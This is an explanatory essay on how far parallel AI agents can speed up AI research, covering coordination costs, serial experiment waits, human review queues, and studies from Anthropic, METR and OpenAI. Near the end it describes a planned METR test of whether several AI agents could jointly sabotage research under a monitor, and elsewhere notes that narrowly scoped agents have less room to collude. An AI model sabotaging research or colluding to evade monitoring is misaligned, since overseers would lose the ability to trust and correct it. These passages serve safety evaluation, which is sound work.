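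The ceiling complicates forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an ever-increasing rate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI automates AI research, feedback loops could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. To test this, researchers usually compare the past growth of algorithmic efficiency with that of research effort. Research effort combines human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains. If efficiency has grown faster than effort, the standard models predict an explosion. Trammell argues that forecasters also need to know how fast the ceiling rises.

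| How fast the ceiling on parallel work rises | What happens once AI does all the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | Progress explodes, as in the standard models |
| Slower than research effort, but faster than technology as a whole | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before but does not keep accelerating |

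Trammell expects automation to raise the ceiling a long way at first, because copies of one AI start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies also tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI could also speed up research even without more researchers, by getting better at judging what to try.

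The factory example is convincing evidence that some ceiling exists at any given moment, but it doesn't show whether the ceiling for AI research is a hundred agents or a hundred million. Trammell concludes only that the limit might delay an explosion. To measure the ceiling, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for the same length of time. Because every group would start from the same program, the comparison would separate the effect of crowding from the effect of later improvements being harder to find. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise the ceiling.

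In the longer paper behind the article, Trammell also suggests studying the speedrun's history. If the improvements work just as well separately, people could have discovered them at the same time, but if they work only in combination, people probably had to find them one after another. One way to check would be to add each later improvement by itself to the original 45-minute program.

Existing agent runs don't settle the question. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps, and made about 10,000 runs. The better agent cut the record by 2 percent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Without a comparison between larger and smaller groups of agents, nobody can tell whether a third agent would have helped. *GitSwarm* (2026), which describes a system for agents that share experiments through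 a common code store, warns that steadily improving results don't show how much the agents gained from one another's discoveries. Measuring that requires tracing which earlier experiments each agent used.

### More researchers and faster researchers

A laboratory can also run each AI researcher faster, which doesn't add workers to coordinate. With an exponent of 0.4, having 50 times more workers is equivalent to making the original workers 50^0.4, or about 4.8, times faster. To match workers who are 50 times faster, the laboratory would need nearly 18,000 times as many at the original speed. The 0.4 figure comes from the discussion of a thought experiment, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025). A commenter there described it as about the harshest penalty they had heard of and believed it came from studies of software engineering, so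 it's a rough guide at best.

The thought experiment compares three companies with the same total computing power but very different amounts of time and staff. It measures computing power in H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | All as good as the world's 100 best |
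| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times faster than a person. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, and Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. They argue that AutomatedCorp should have a similar advantage over NormalCorp, of at least 10x and probably around 20x, unless for some reason extra labour stops helping at just today's level. Aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans could run the same thought experiment, and they would be wrong to conclude that human-speed researchers would hardly speed up research.

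SlowCorp's staff is only five times smaller than NormalCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is 50 times larger, in an attempt to allow for crowding. This is equivalent to raising the first gap to the power 0.7 and the second to the power 0.3, so each counts as a factor of about three. One reader still thought 10x more likely than 20x, since a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over.

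A more serious objection concerns SlowCorp, which has 625,000 chips for every researcher but only a week to work, less time than a normal large training run takes. One reader argued that it would fail mainly because today's research methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. If the field had always had few researchers and abundant chips, it would have automated more of its experiments and learned to finish large runs in a day. SlowCorp would then do better, and its poor performance in our world would be weaker evidence of what AutomatedCorp could gain. Greenblatt and Lifland had argued that AI research is not so sensitive to this ratio, because computing power had grown more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years before they wrote. The reader replied that the field had time to adapt to that growth.

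For serial depth, the biggest limitation of Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment is that AutomatedCorp has 50 years, which would allow training runs that last five years. They tell readers to ignore this advantage, because a real company with fast AI researchers would have only one calendar year. The thought experiment is therefore mainly about how much good thinking can get out of a fixed amount of computing power, and it doesn't show that fast thinkers could avoid waiting for a run to finish.

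That waiting matters more when runs are longer. Suppose a researcher needs eight hours between runs to interpret the result and code the next test, and an AI does this 50 times faster. If each run takes an hour, a round shrinks from nine hours to about 70 minutes, a speedup of 7.8x. If each run takes a day, the speedup is 1.3x. If each run takes a month, the speedup is only 1 percent, and the laboratory can complete at most 12 successive rounds a year, however fast its researchers think.

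### What researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company that replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times faster. This would multiply the company's thinking by 900, while its computing power for experiments grew at the usual rate. The researchers' estimates, made in March 2024, differed widely.

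| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Speedup of overall progress | Gain from using smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x over the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3x over 30 years' worth | 5 percent |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x over 5 years' worth | More than from removing all bugs, which would give 1.5x to 2x |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly much more | 20x over 60 years' worth | 10x |
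| 4 | 10x | 10x over 3 years' worth, about 3x over 10 years' worth | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | 3x over 3 years' worth, 5x to 10x over 10 years' worth | 15 to 20 percent |

The gains in the last column apply to the experimental part of a project. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Crowding alone would not explain such low numbers, because even with an exponent of 0.4, 30 copies working 30 times faster would match the original staff working 117 times faster. If we apply Amdahl's law and treat thinking as instant, a speedup of 2x implies that half of the original time goes to things AI researchers cannot shorten, and 20x implies a twentieth.

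The researchers also disagreed about how the speedup would change over time. Researcher 4's estimates imply that it would shrink, while those of researchers 1 and 5 imply that it would grow. Because the interviewers recruited only five people, through their contacts, the range of answers is more informative than any average.

Some of the waiting has little to do with how long a run takes. One of the people Owen interviewed kept a large spreadsheet scheduling planned experiments. Another described launching batches of experiments and then making sure that cluster faults did not stop them. An AI can do much of this as short tasks, and if it notices at midnight that a run has failed, the laboratory doesn't have to wait until morning to deal with it. Three of the eight interviewees also said that AI agents themselves need computing power, which a laboratory might prefer to use for experiments.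 Faster researchers could make this problem worse.

### How far small runs can replace large ones

The estimates in the table's last column range from 5 percent to 10x. The researcher who gave the lowest estimate also expected the least overall progress, and the one who gave the highest expected the most. Small runs matter so much because they shorten every round. Suppose a project has to answer ten questions in sequence, and a large run takes 30 days. Using only large runs, the project takes 300 days. If one-day runs can answer the first nine questions, it takes 39 days, although its serial depth is still ten.

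According to researchers whom Forethought interviewed, most of the time a small experiment takes is already spent waiting for someone to write code, so AI could speed these experiments up the most. But a method can fail in a small model and work in a large one. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on models of that size could have wrongly discarded it. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports that the efficiency gains from algorithms developed between 2012 and 2023 grew as models got larger, so small tests would have underestimated them.

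The opposite error also happens, when an idea looks good in small tests but brings no gain, or does harm, at larger scale. A reader of the slow-corporations essay pointed out that researchers have published many such ideas, and guessed that developers usually confirm a new algorithm with at least a hundredth of the computing power they will use for the final model. In the ten-question project, if a large run contradicted the small ones, the team would have to return to an earlier question, which would add at least another 30 days.

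Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* responds to the objection that machine learning is an empirical science, in which nobody can know what works without running the experiment. It argues that thinking can probably replace computing power more easily in AI research than in other fields, and that there is a good chance the compute bottleneck will slow an intelligence explosion only in its late stages. In the discussion of the slow corporations, a commenter suggested that a company could get around the bottleneck by building a smaller final model, so that many of its experiments would be close to full size. The commenter estimated that training with a thousand times less computing power would lose a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. That trade is reasonable only if research then goes much faster at the smaller scale, and if a model of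 that size can have the abilities the company wants.

Under decomposed automation, shorter runs also increase the share of a project's time spent waiting for people. If a person takes four hours to read each result and choose the next experiment, those four hours are a seventh of each round when a run takes 24 hours, and four-fifths when it takes one hour.

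## What happens when many agents share one project

Dividing a project among several agents creates work that a single agent would not have. Suppose four agents share the coding in the recipe project, with one each writing the data loader, the training program, the scoring code and the tests. Each agent must be briefed on what the experiment is for and how its part must fit the other three. The data loader and the training program may each pass their own tests but fail together, because one counts batches from zero and the other from one. Two agents may write the same function. If the scoring code contains an early mistake, every comparison that relies on it will be wrong. A team's coordination cost is the time and computing power it spends on briefing, fitting pieces together, duplicated effort and repairs.

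### When another worker slows the project

Fred Brooks ran into these costs while managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. He added programmers when the project fell behind, and later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers take time to become useful, and experienced staff have to stop work to teach them. Communication also grows faster than the team. Four people form six pairs that may need to talk, 16 people form 120, and 100 people form 4,950.

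Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", and it only partly applies to AI agents. A new copy of a model can already program, but it has no information about the project until it reads the instructions and code.

Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, gives a formula that adds such costs to Amdahl's law. For N workers,

speedup = N / (1 + s(N − 1) + kN(N − 1))

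Here s measures the time workers lose queueing for something only one can use at a time, and k measures the time spent keeping each pair of workers consistent. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) dates the formula to 1993. If k is zero, it becomes Amdahl's law with s as the serial fraction. If k is above zero, the last term grows with the square of the team's size, so at some point adding another worker reduces the team's total output. The values in this example are invented.

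| Workers | Speedup with queueing only (s = 0.05, k = 0) | Speedup with pairwise costs too (s = 0.05, k = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1x | 1x |
| 4 | 3.48x | 3.31x |
| 8 | 5.93x | 4.91x |
| 14 | 8.48x | 5.47x |
| 32 | 12.5x | 4.26x |
| 100 | 16.8x | 1.80x |
| 200 | 18.3x | 0.95x |

The best team size is √((1 − s)/k), which is about 14 here. A team of more than (1 − s)/k workers, which is 190 here, is slower than one worker alone. Gunther derived the formula for computer processors and compared the pairwise term to Brooks's law. For a team of agents, s and k depend on how the team organises its work.

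Cursor, which makes a code editor, let agents claim tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same one. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three. If queueing caused the whole loss, the serial fraction s was between 0.30 and 0.47, and a team of any size would have stayed below about 3.4 times the speed of one agent. Cursor later switched to planning agents that create tasks, workers that carry them out, and a judge that decides when the project is finished. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, quotes the company's report that hundreds of agents then worked on one project at the same time and wrote more than a million lines of code.

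Agents can also lose time waiting for the slowest agent. In an experiment in *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents planned the movements of robots that had to avoid colliding, and each round lasted until the slowest agent had finished. Three agents on one map finished 1.78 times faster than if the same work had been done in sequence. Six agents, split between two maps that didn't affect each other, finished 2.49 times faster. Doubling the team increased the speedup by only 40 percent, even though the added work was independent.

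### Divisible and sequential tasks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: agents that never communicated, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debated as equals, and a mixture of the last two. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total budget of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

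| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Change with no communication | Change with an orchestrator | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

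In financial analysis, one agent working alone had a success rate of 34.9 percent, and using several agents with an orchestrator raised it to 63.1 percent. One agent could look into regulatory news, another into company filings and a third into a company's operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

The Minecraft tasks were short chains of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. In an orchestrated team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting. Using separate agents for the first two jobs added nothing, and the messages between agents used up tokens they needed for thinking. Across all the tasks, orchestrated teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents.

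An orchestrator can also stop errors from spreading. Agents that never communicated forgot or ignored an established fact in 24.1 percent of cases, compared with 8.3 percent for orchestrated teams. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams without communication and 4.4-fold in orchestrated ones, but these figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The difference in task failure rates was much smaller, with teams without communication failing 63 percent of the time and single agents 53 percent.

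The paper also proposes a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, because there is less left to gain. The evidence for this threshold is mixed. Single agents exceeded it on the Minecraft tasks, but those tasks were also sequential, so either fact could explain the losses. Debating teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks, where the single-agent success rate was even further above the threshold. The statistical effect behind the threshold is also no longer significant once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks.

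Whether a task divides well seems to matter more. On a sixth set of tasks, done by typing commands to a computer, single agents succeeded 34.4 percent of the time, almost the same as in financial analysis. But adding an orchestrator lowered that rate by 19 percent.

The fixed token budget is this experiment's biggest limitation for a laboratory that wants speed. Each attempt had about 4,800 tokens in total, or a few pages of text, so every message between agents left fewer tokens for reasoning. A laboratory could give each agent a full budget and finish divisible work sooner at a higher price. It would probably save little time on the Minecraft tasks, because each step depends on the previous one.

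### Sixteen agents with the same bug

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a much larger project whose work could be divided among agents at first but became sequential halfway through. In early 2026, he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, for the programming language C. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. The project cost just under $20,000.

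Without an orchestrating agent, each agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and deleted the file. Every session began with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini had the agents keep notes on the project. The agents still spent significant time working out the project's current state, and they often rewrote functions that already existed. One agent's job was to find and merge the duplicates.

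At first the work divided easily, because the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests and each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of them, each agent tried to compile a different small program. Then they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is effectively one test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

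Carlini solved this with GCC, an established, working compiler. A new test compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If Linux then ran, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files. Bugs that appeared only when two particular files were compiled together needed a further search.

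A new training recipe has no equivalent of GCC that already gives the right answer. The agents also knew what kind of program they were building. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has created several widely used compilers, reviewed the code and compared it to a "competent textbook implementation". Even so, the agents eventually reached a limit, and new features and fixes often broke working parts. Carlini also did much of the orchestration himself, since most of his effort went into the tests and other feedback that guided the agents' next steps.

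### A million steps without an error

Before these agents existed, Ought (2020) tested whether a group of people can do complex thinking when each member has very little context. Each participant judged only one step of an argument for a claim about a film review, without seeing the review or the other steps. People who judged a claim without any argument could not tell true claims from false ones. Combining judgments of the separate steps did better than chance, because arguments for false claims sometimes contained a step that looked implausible by itself. This worked for only some of the arguments, and Ought described its analysis as exploratory. This kind of check can't catch a mistake that is visible only when someone compares two steps.

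Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the idea much further. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that makes one error in every thousand moves would be almost certain to fail. The researchers gave each move to a separate agent and had several agents vote on it:

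1. An agent receives the rules, the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The program discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since a confused model tends to produce such answers.
3. The program collects answers from more agents until one answer has three more votes than any other.
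4. The program gives the winning position to the agent responsible for the next move.

Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, the system completed every move correctly. To see why voting helps so much, let p be the chance that one vote is right, and suppose all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

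When p is 99.9 percent, a single vote per move leads to about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35 percent chance of finishing without any error, and a lead of three raises that to 99.9 percent. The lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks remain practical. Giving each agent several moves at once makes voting take far more computation, because two agents are less likely to return the same sequence.

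This is the strongest evidence that splitting work into tiny pieces can make it reliable, but it doesn't show that splitting makes work faster. The votes on one move can happen at the same time, but each move depends on the position left by the one before, so more than a million moves must still be made one after another.

Research also differs from the puzzle in ways that matter for voting. Meyerson and colleagues put the full strategy in every prompt, so no agent had to work out what the steps were. Each agent needed only a short description, and a program could check whether two answers matched. In the recipe project, nobody knows the full list of steps before the first results arrive, and two sensible proposals for the next experiment will rarely be identical.

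Voting also works only if each vote is more likely to be right than wrong and errors are largely independent. Copies of one model tend to share biases, so asking more of them could make a wrong answer win more reliably. Even in the puzzle, one move needed 18 rounds before an answer won.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, meaning the ideas and plans that determine what to execute. In preliminary experiments, they let agents choose how to divide a problem and got promising results on multiplying large numbers, but this is far from planning research. For now, the method best suits the short tasks within decomposed automation. The researchers also expect safety benefits, since people can audit and isolate an agent that sees only one step, and such agents have less opportunity to collude.

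### Agent teams in machine-learning research

By late 2026, several groups had tested teams of agents on machine-learning problems, mostly ones where a program could score each attempt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, asked how best to use 100 copies of a small model for 12 hours. They compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum, and kept the best result from each setup. The ten teams won on ten of 12 tasks, including two of the three in machine learning, and scored 27 percent higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where it was tried, by 8 to 30 percent.

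One task was to write a program that classifies the points in a network. Lone agents averaged 52.1, with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts is about 2.51 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten is about 1.54 above it. This predicts a best score of 81.7 from 100 lone agents and 92.1 from ten teams, a gain of 13 percent. The measured gain was 17 percent. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it has to rely on a better average. But on all four tasks where the researchers tried teams that large, the average score fell as the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

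Adding agents also helped more than adding time on this task. Doubling a lone agent's session from six hours to 12 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Using two agents that shared notes for six hours, at the same cost, raised the average by 5.4 points.

Wang and colleagues also tried a managing agent, which assigned the work and was the only agent the others could talk to. Teams with a manager did worse than both independent agents and teams with a forum on all three tasks where the paper compares them. The workers had to wait for the manager and couldn't build on each other's discoveries directly. The orchestrator in the financial tasks had a more useful job, because it combined findings on different subjects. We can't tell from either result how well a human orchestrator would do.

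The decline in very large teams is less certain than the benefit of small ones. The researchers ran each large team only one to five times, and in the largest teams the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts. Better software might move the peak. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents, but token use doesn't measure speed.

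Adding agents does not always improve the result. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent, four independent agents and a team of four that communicated, giving each setup the same total budget. On one of the four tasks, improving a program that trains a small language model for five minutes, the single agent and the four independent agents reached the same average score of 0.980 (lower is better). Four agents running at once might still reach that score in about a quarter of the time, which could help a laboratory in a hurry, but each would need chips for its own training runs.

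The communicating team did better, at 0.961, but it also had the advantage of restarts. Three times during the project, every agent discarded its notes and history and started again from the team's best program. Without these restarts, agents on all the tasks gradually made smaller and more cautious changes. In a separate test on a programming contest, a team that had stopped improving gained 1.4 percent by continuing and 9.2 percent by restarting, and restarting cost about 60 percent as much. Bringing a new agent up to date therefore partly means deciding what to leave out, since a full record of failed attempts can hold it back.

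Agents also need a reason to share their work. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent several days on post-training, the stage that turns a newly trained language model into a useful assistant. For almost 16 hours they read one another's files but wrote no notes for their teammates. Then the operator told them that only the team's final result would count. Within six hours, all four had adopted a useful change that one of them had made. From hour 21 on, every new best model was either a merge of several agents' models or the result of training such a merge further. Combining work was unusually easy in this case because the agents could average the numbers inside their models.

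In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents improved the programs that control robots. Each agent tested a different idea on its own robot and copied successful changes from the others. Adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a program that worked well.

All of these projects had a clear measure of success, which much research lacks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) distinguishes research that a program can score from research that people have to judge. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

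### Which projects gain from more agents

More agents are most likely to speed up a project if each can finish and check its part without waiting for the others. In the recipe project, agents could work this way when comparing six unrelated training tricks, but not when finding out why one large run had failed, unless someone could reproduce the failure in several small tests.

The gain also depends on how much each agent has to know. If the instructions fit on a page, ten agents can start almost immediately, but if each needs to study six months of experiments, the same reading gets done ten times. How easily the results can be combined matters just as much. A trustworthy automatic score lets the laboratory keep the best of many attempts and ignore the rest. Otherwise, a person may have to read and reconcile them all, and extra agents then make the queue for review longer.

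When a problem can be scored automatically, several separate teams of around ten agents are a sensible starting point. Fewer agents are probably better when people must judge the results, though nobody has tested this directly. A laboratory can sometimes redesign a sequential problem so that agents can work on it in parallel, but the redesign may take more insight than the work that follows. In the compiler project, a person, Carlini, wrote the test that let the 16 agents work on different bugs.

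## How much work one person can plan and review

Someone who directs several agents has to write their instructions, answer their questions and judge their results, all within a working day. Beyond a certain number of agents, each additional agent spends most of its time waiting for that person.

### How many agents one person can keep busy

Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before anyone ran teams of language models. In 2003, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed measuring fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep busy. If a robot works by itself for R minutes and then needs A minutes of attention,

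fan-out = (R + A)/A

If an agent works for 54 minutes and then needs six minutes of a person's time, one person can manage ten agents, a fan-out of 60/6. The person spends six minutes with each agent in turn, reading its result and setting its next task, and returns to the first agent after an hour, just as it finishes.

Those six minutes have to include remembering what the agent was doing. If switching between ten unrelated experiments adds three minutes to each visit, the fan-out falls to seven.

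A high fan-out does not mean fast research. Suppose a new model does the same tasks ten times faster, in 5.4 minutes each, but its results take just as long to read. The fan-out drops to 1.9, yet the person still gets through ten tasks an hour. If each task needs six minutes of a person's attention, that person can handle at most ten an hour, however many agents there are and however fast they work. To get more out of the same person, a laboratory has to reduce the attention each task needs or make each task larger.

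### The queue for review

The fan-out formula assumes that agents finish at regular intervals, but three may finish at once, and one result may take a minute to read while the next takes 20. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much delay this variation causes.

Suppose finished tasks arrive at random, q per hour on average, and each review takes m hours on average but varies a lot. The reviewer is then busy for a share u = qm of the time. Let T be the average time from the end of a task to the end of its review. A new result finds qT others ahead of it on average, each of which takes m hours, and then needs its own review. So T = qTm + m, which gives

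T = m/(1 − u)

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before a six-minute review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 1.9 hours |
| 99% | 9.9 hours |

A reviewer who goes from 90 to 95 percent busy gets through about 6 percent more work, but each result waits twice as long. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waits would be half as long but would still rise just as steeply near full load.

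Agents waiting for a review don't produce more work, so with a fixed number of agents the queue can't grow without limit. Here, the averages are still 54 and six minutes, but both times vary at random.

| Agents | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Tasks finished per hour | Average wait for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 4.8 | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 8.3 | 12 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 9.8 | 32 minutes |
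| 20 | 99.9% | 10.0 | 60 minutes |

Going from 10 agents to 20 raises output by a fifth and makes each result wait five times as long for review. An hour's delay does little harm when the results are independent tests of small ideas, but if one of them determines the settings for the next large run, the whole project stops for that hour. The reviewer can limit the damage by reading results on the critical path first, but needs to know which those are. Leaving reviewers some spare time also helps, though a manager may see it as waste.

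### The cost of keeping tasks short

Longer tasks need fewer instructions for the same amount of work. To see how much this matters, let h be the length of a task, measured by how many hours it would take a person. Suppose writing the instructions takes a hours whatever the length, and reviewing takes b hours for each hour of work. The person then spends a + bh hours on work that would have taken h hours to do, so even with instant agents the speedup is at most

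h/(a + bh) = 1/(a/h + b)

To illustrate with invented values, let a be 0.1 hours (six minutes) per task and b be 0.05 hours (three minutes) per hour of work.

| Length of task | Person's time per task | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 7.5 minutes | 4x |
| 2 hours | 12 minutes | 10x |
| 8 hours | 30 minutes | 16x |
| 40 hours | 2.1 hours | 19x |

The person spends four-fifths of their time writing instructions when tasks take half an hour, and four-fifths reviewing when tasks take eight hours. However long the tasks get, the speedup stays below 1/b, or 20x, where b is review time as a fraction of task length.

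This calculation assumes that agents always succeed, and they fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose an agent's chance of success is 2^(−h/H), where H is its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If the person has to write new instructions and review the work again after every failure, a task takes 2^(h/H) attempts on average, and

speedup = 2^(−h/H)/(a/h + b)

| Horizon H | Half-hour tasks | Four-hour tasks | Best length | Speedup at best length |
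|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3.4x | 3.3x | 1.6 hours | 5.1x |
| 8 hours | 3.8x | 9.4x | 3.9 hours | 9.4x |
| 64 hours | 4.0x | 12.8x | 12.6 hours | 15.1x |
| 200 hours | 4.0x | 13.1x | 23 hours | 17.0x |

The best task length grows much more slowly than the horizon. When the horizon rises from eight hours to 64, the best task becomes only about three times longer, and the speedup rises by 60 percent. This helps decomposed automation. A laboratory that has agents with a 64-hour horizon but limits tasks to four hours for safety still gets 85 percent of the best possible speedup. With a half-hour limit, it would get about a quarter.

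The exact figures shouldn't be taken seriously, since they depend on two made-up inputs. The formula also leaves out how long the agents take, the queue for review, and planning for the whole project, such as deciding which question to study. People often repair a failed result rather than start again, which makes long tasks more attractive than they look here. But reviewers miss some failures, and the formula doesn't count the effort of redoing later work that relied on them. Doubling a task's length may also more than double the review time, because the reviewer has to check how more pieces fit together.

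### Two simulated days at METR

In early 2026, METR simulated this kind of work in a two-hour game run by Kwa. Three METR researchers, one of them a manager, played themselves, with their real priorities but with imaginary agents whose time horizon was about 200 hours. METR expected real agents to reach that level in 12 to 18 months. The players wrote down what they and their agents were doing hour by hour, and got through two simulated working days.

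Most players estimated that they had worked three to five times faster than with the AI available in February 2026, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. With the invented figures above, raising the horizon from 12 hours to 200 increases the best speedup by a factor of only 1.6. The players can be right only if better agents also need less instruction and review per task, which the formula does not allow for. Kwa also raises the possibility that the players were too optimistic.

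Agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the players had them. Players spent their time trying to understand the results of tasks that were easy for the agents and checking the work on hard ones. By the second day, one researcher was fully occupied with understanding what his two colleagues' agents had built. It no longer made sense to pursue only the best idea when agents could pursue the best three, but running three projects at once made it harder to stay organised. The players also had to plan for the night, when agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of work, but only on suitable tasks such as improving a well-defined score.

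Kwa then sketched a future METR project to test whether several AI agents could together sabotage research while another system watched them. It would take about 42 days, of which agents would be working for only about eight hours, not counting the runs of the test itself. These are some of the steps that take longer:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| A person thinks of ideas and writes a design | 2 |
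| Leadership gives provisional approval | 2 |
| The test runs on public models | 5 |
| METR waits for access to an unreleased model | 10 |
| METR fine-tunes some public models | 10 |
| Leadership reviews the draft | 5 |
| The AI company reviews the findings | 14 |

If the agents did their eight hours of work instantly, the project would finish less than 1 percent sooner. Most of the waiting is for runs or other people, including some outside METR, and the researcher in charge can't shorten it by reading faster. Kwa expects people to respond by running several projects at once until switching between them becomes too inefficient, and then to use spare time to improve each one.

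One of the players, Tom Cunningham, thought agents could ease the wait for feedback by predicting what colleagues would say, so that a researcher could fix the obvious problems before asking them. He compared his role to running a research laboratory as a professor, who mostly gives advice and reads other people's results. He noted that such professors often lack the time to follow a detailed statistical argument, which gives their students less reason to check it. He was less worried about agents because other agents can easily check their work.

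The game is better evidence of where delays occur than of how fast the work would go. Kwa decided whether the imaginary agents succeeded at tasks with no clear measure of success, and those are the tasks on which a reviewer's time matters most. The game simulated only two days, which is too short to include a two-week external review. METR studies AI models rather than building them, so a laboratory would wait less for outside approval and more for training runs.

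### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its research organisation had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report in November (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours, or roughly two agents running around the clock. Another OpenAI report, using a similar measure, found that only the heaviest 1 percent of the company's users regularly exceeded 60 hours a day in June.

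The typical researcher runs more agents than this during working hours. For more than two-thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once. Such counts in the September report included subagents started by other agents, so a researcher with four agents running may be instructing only one.

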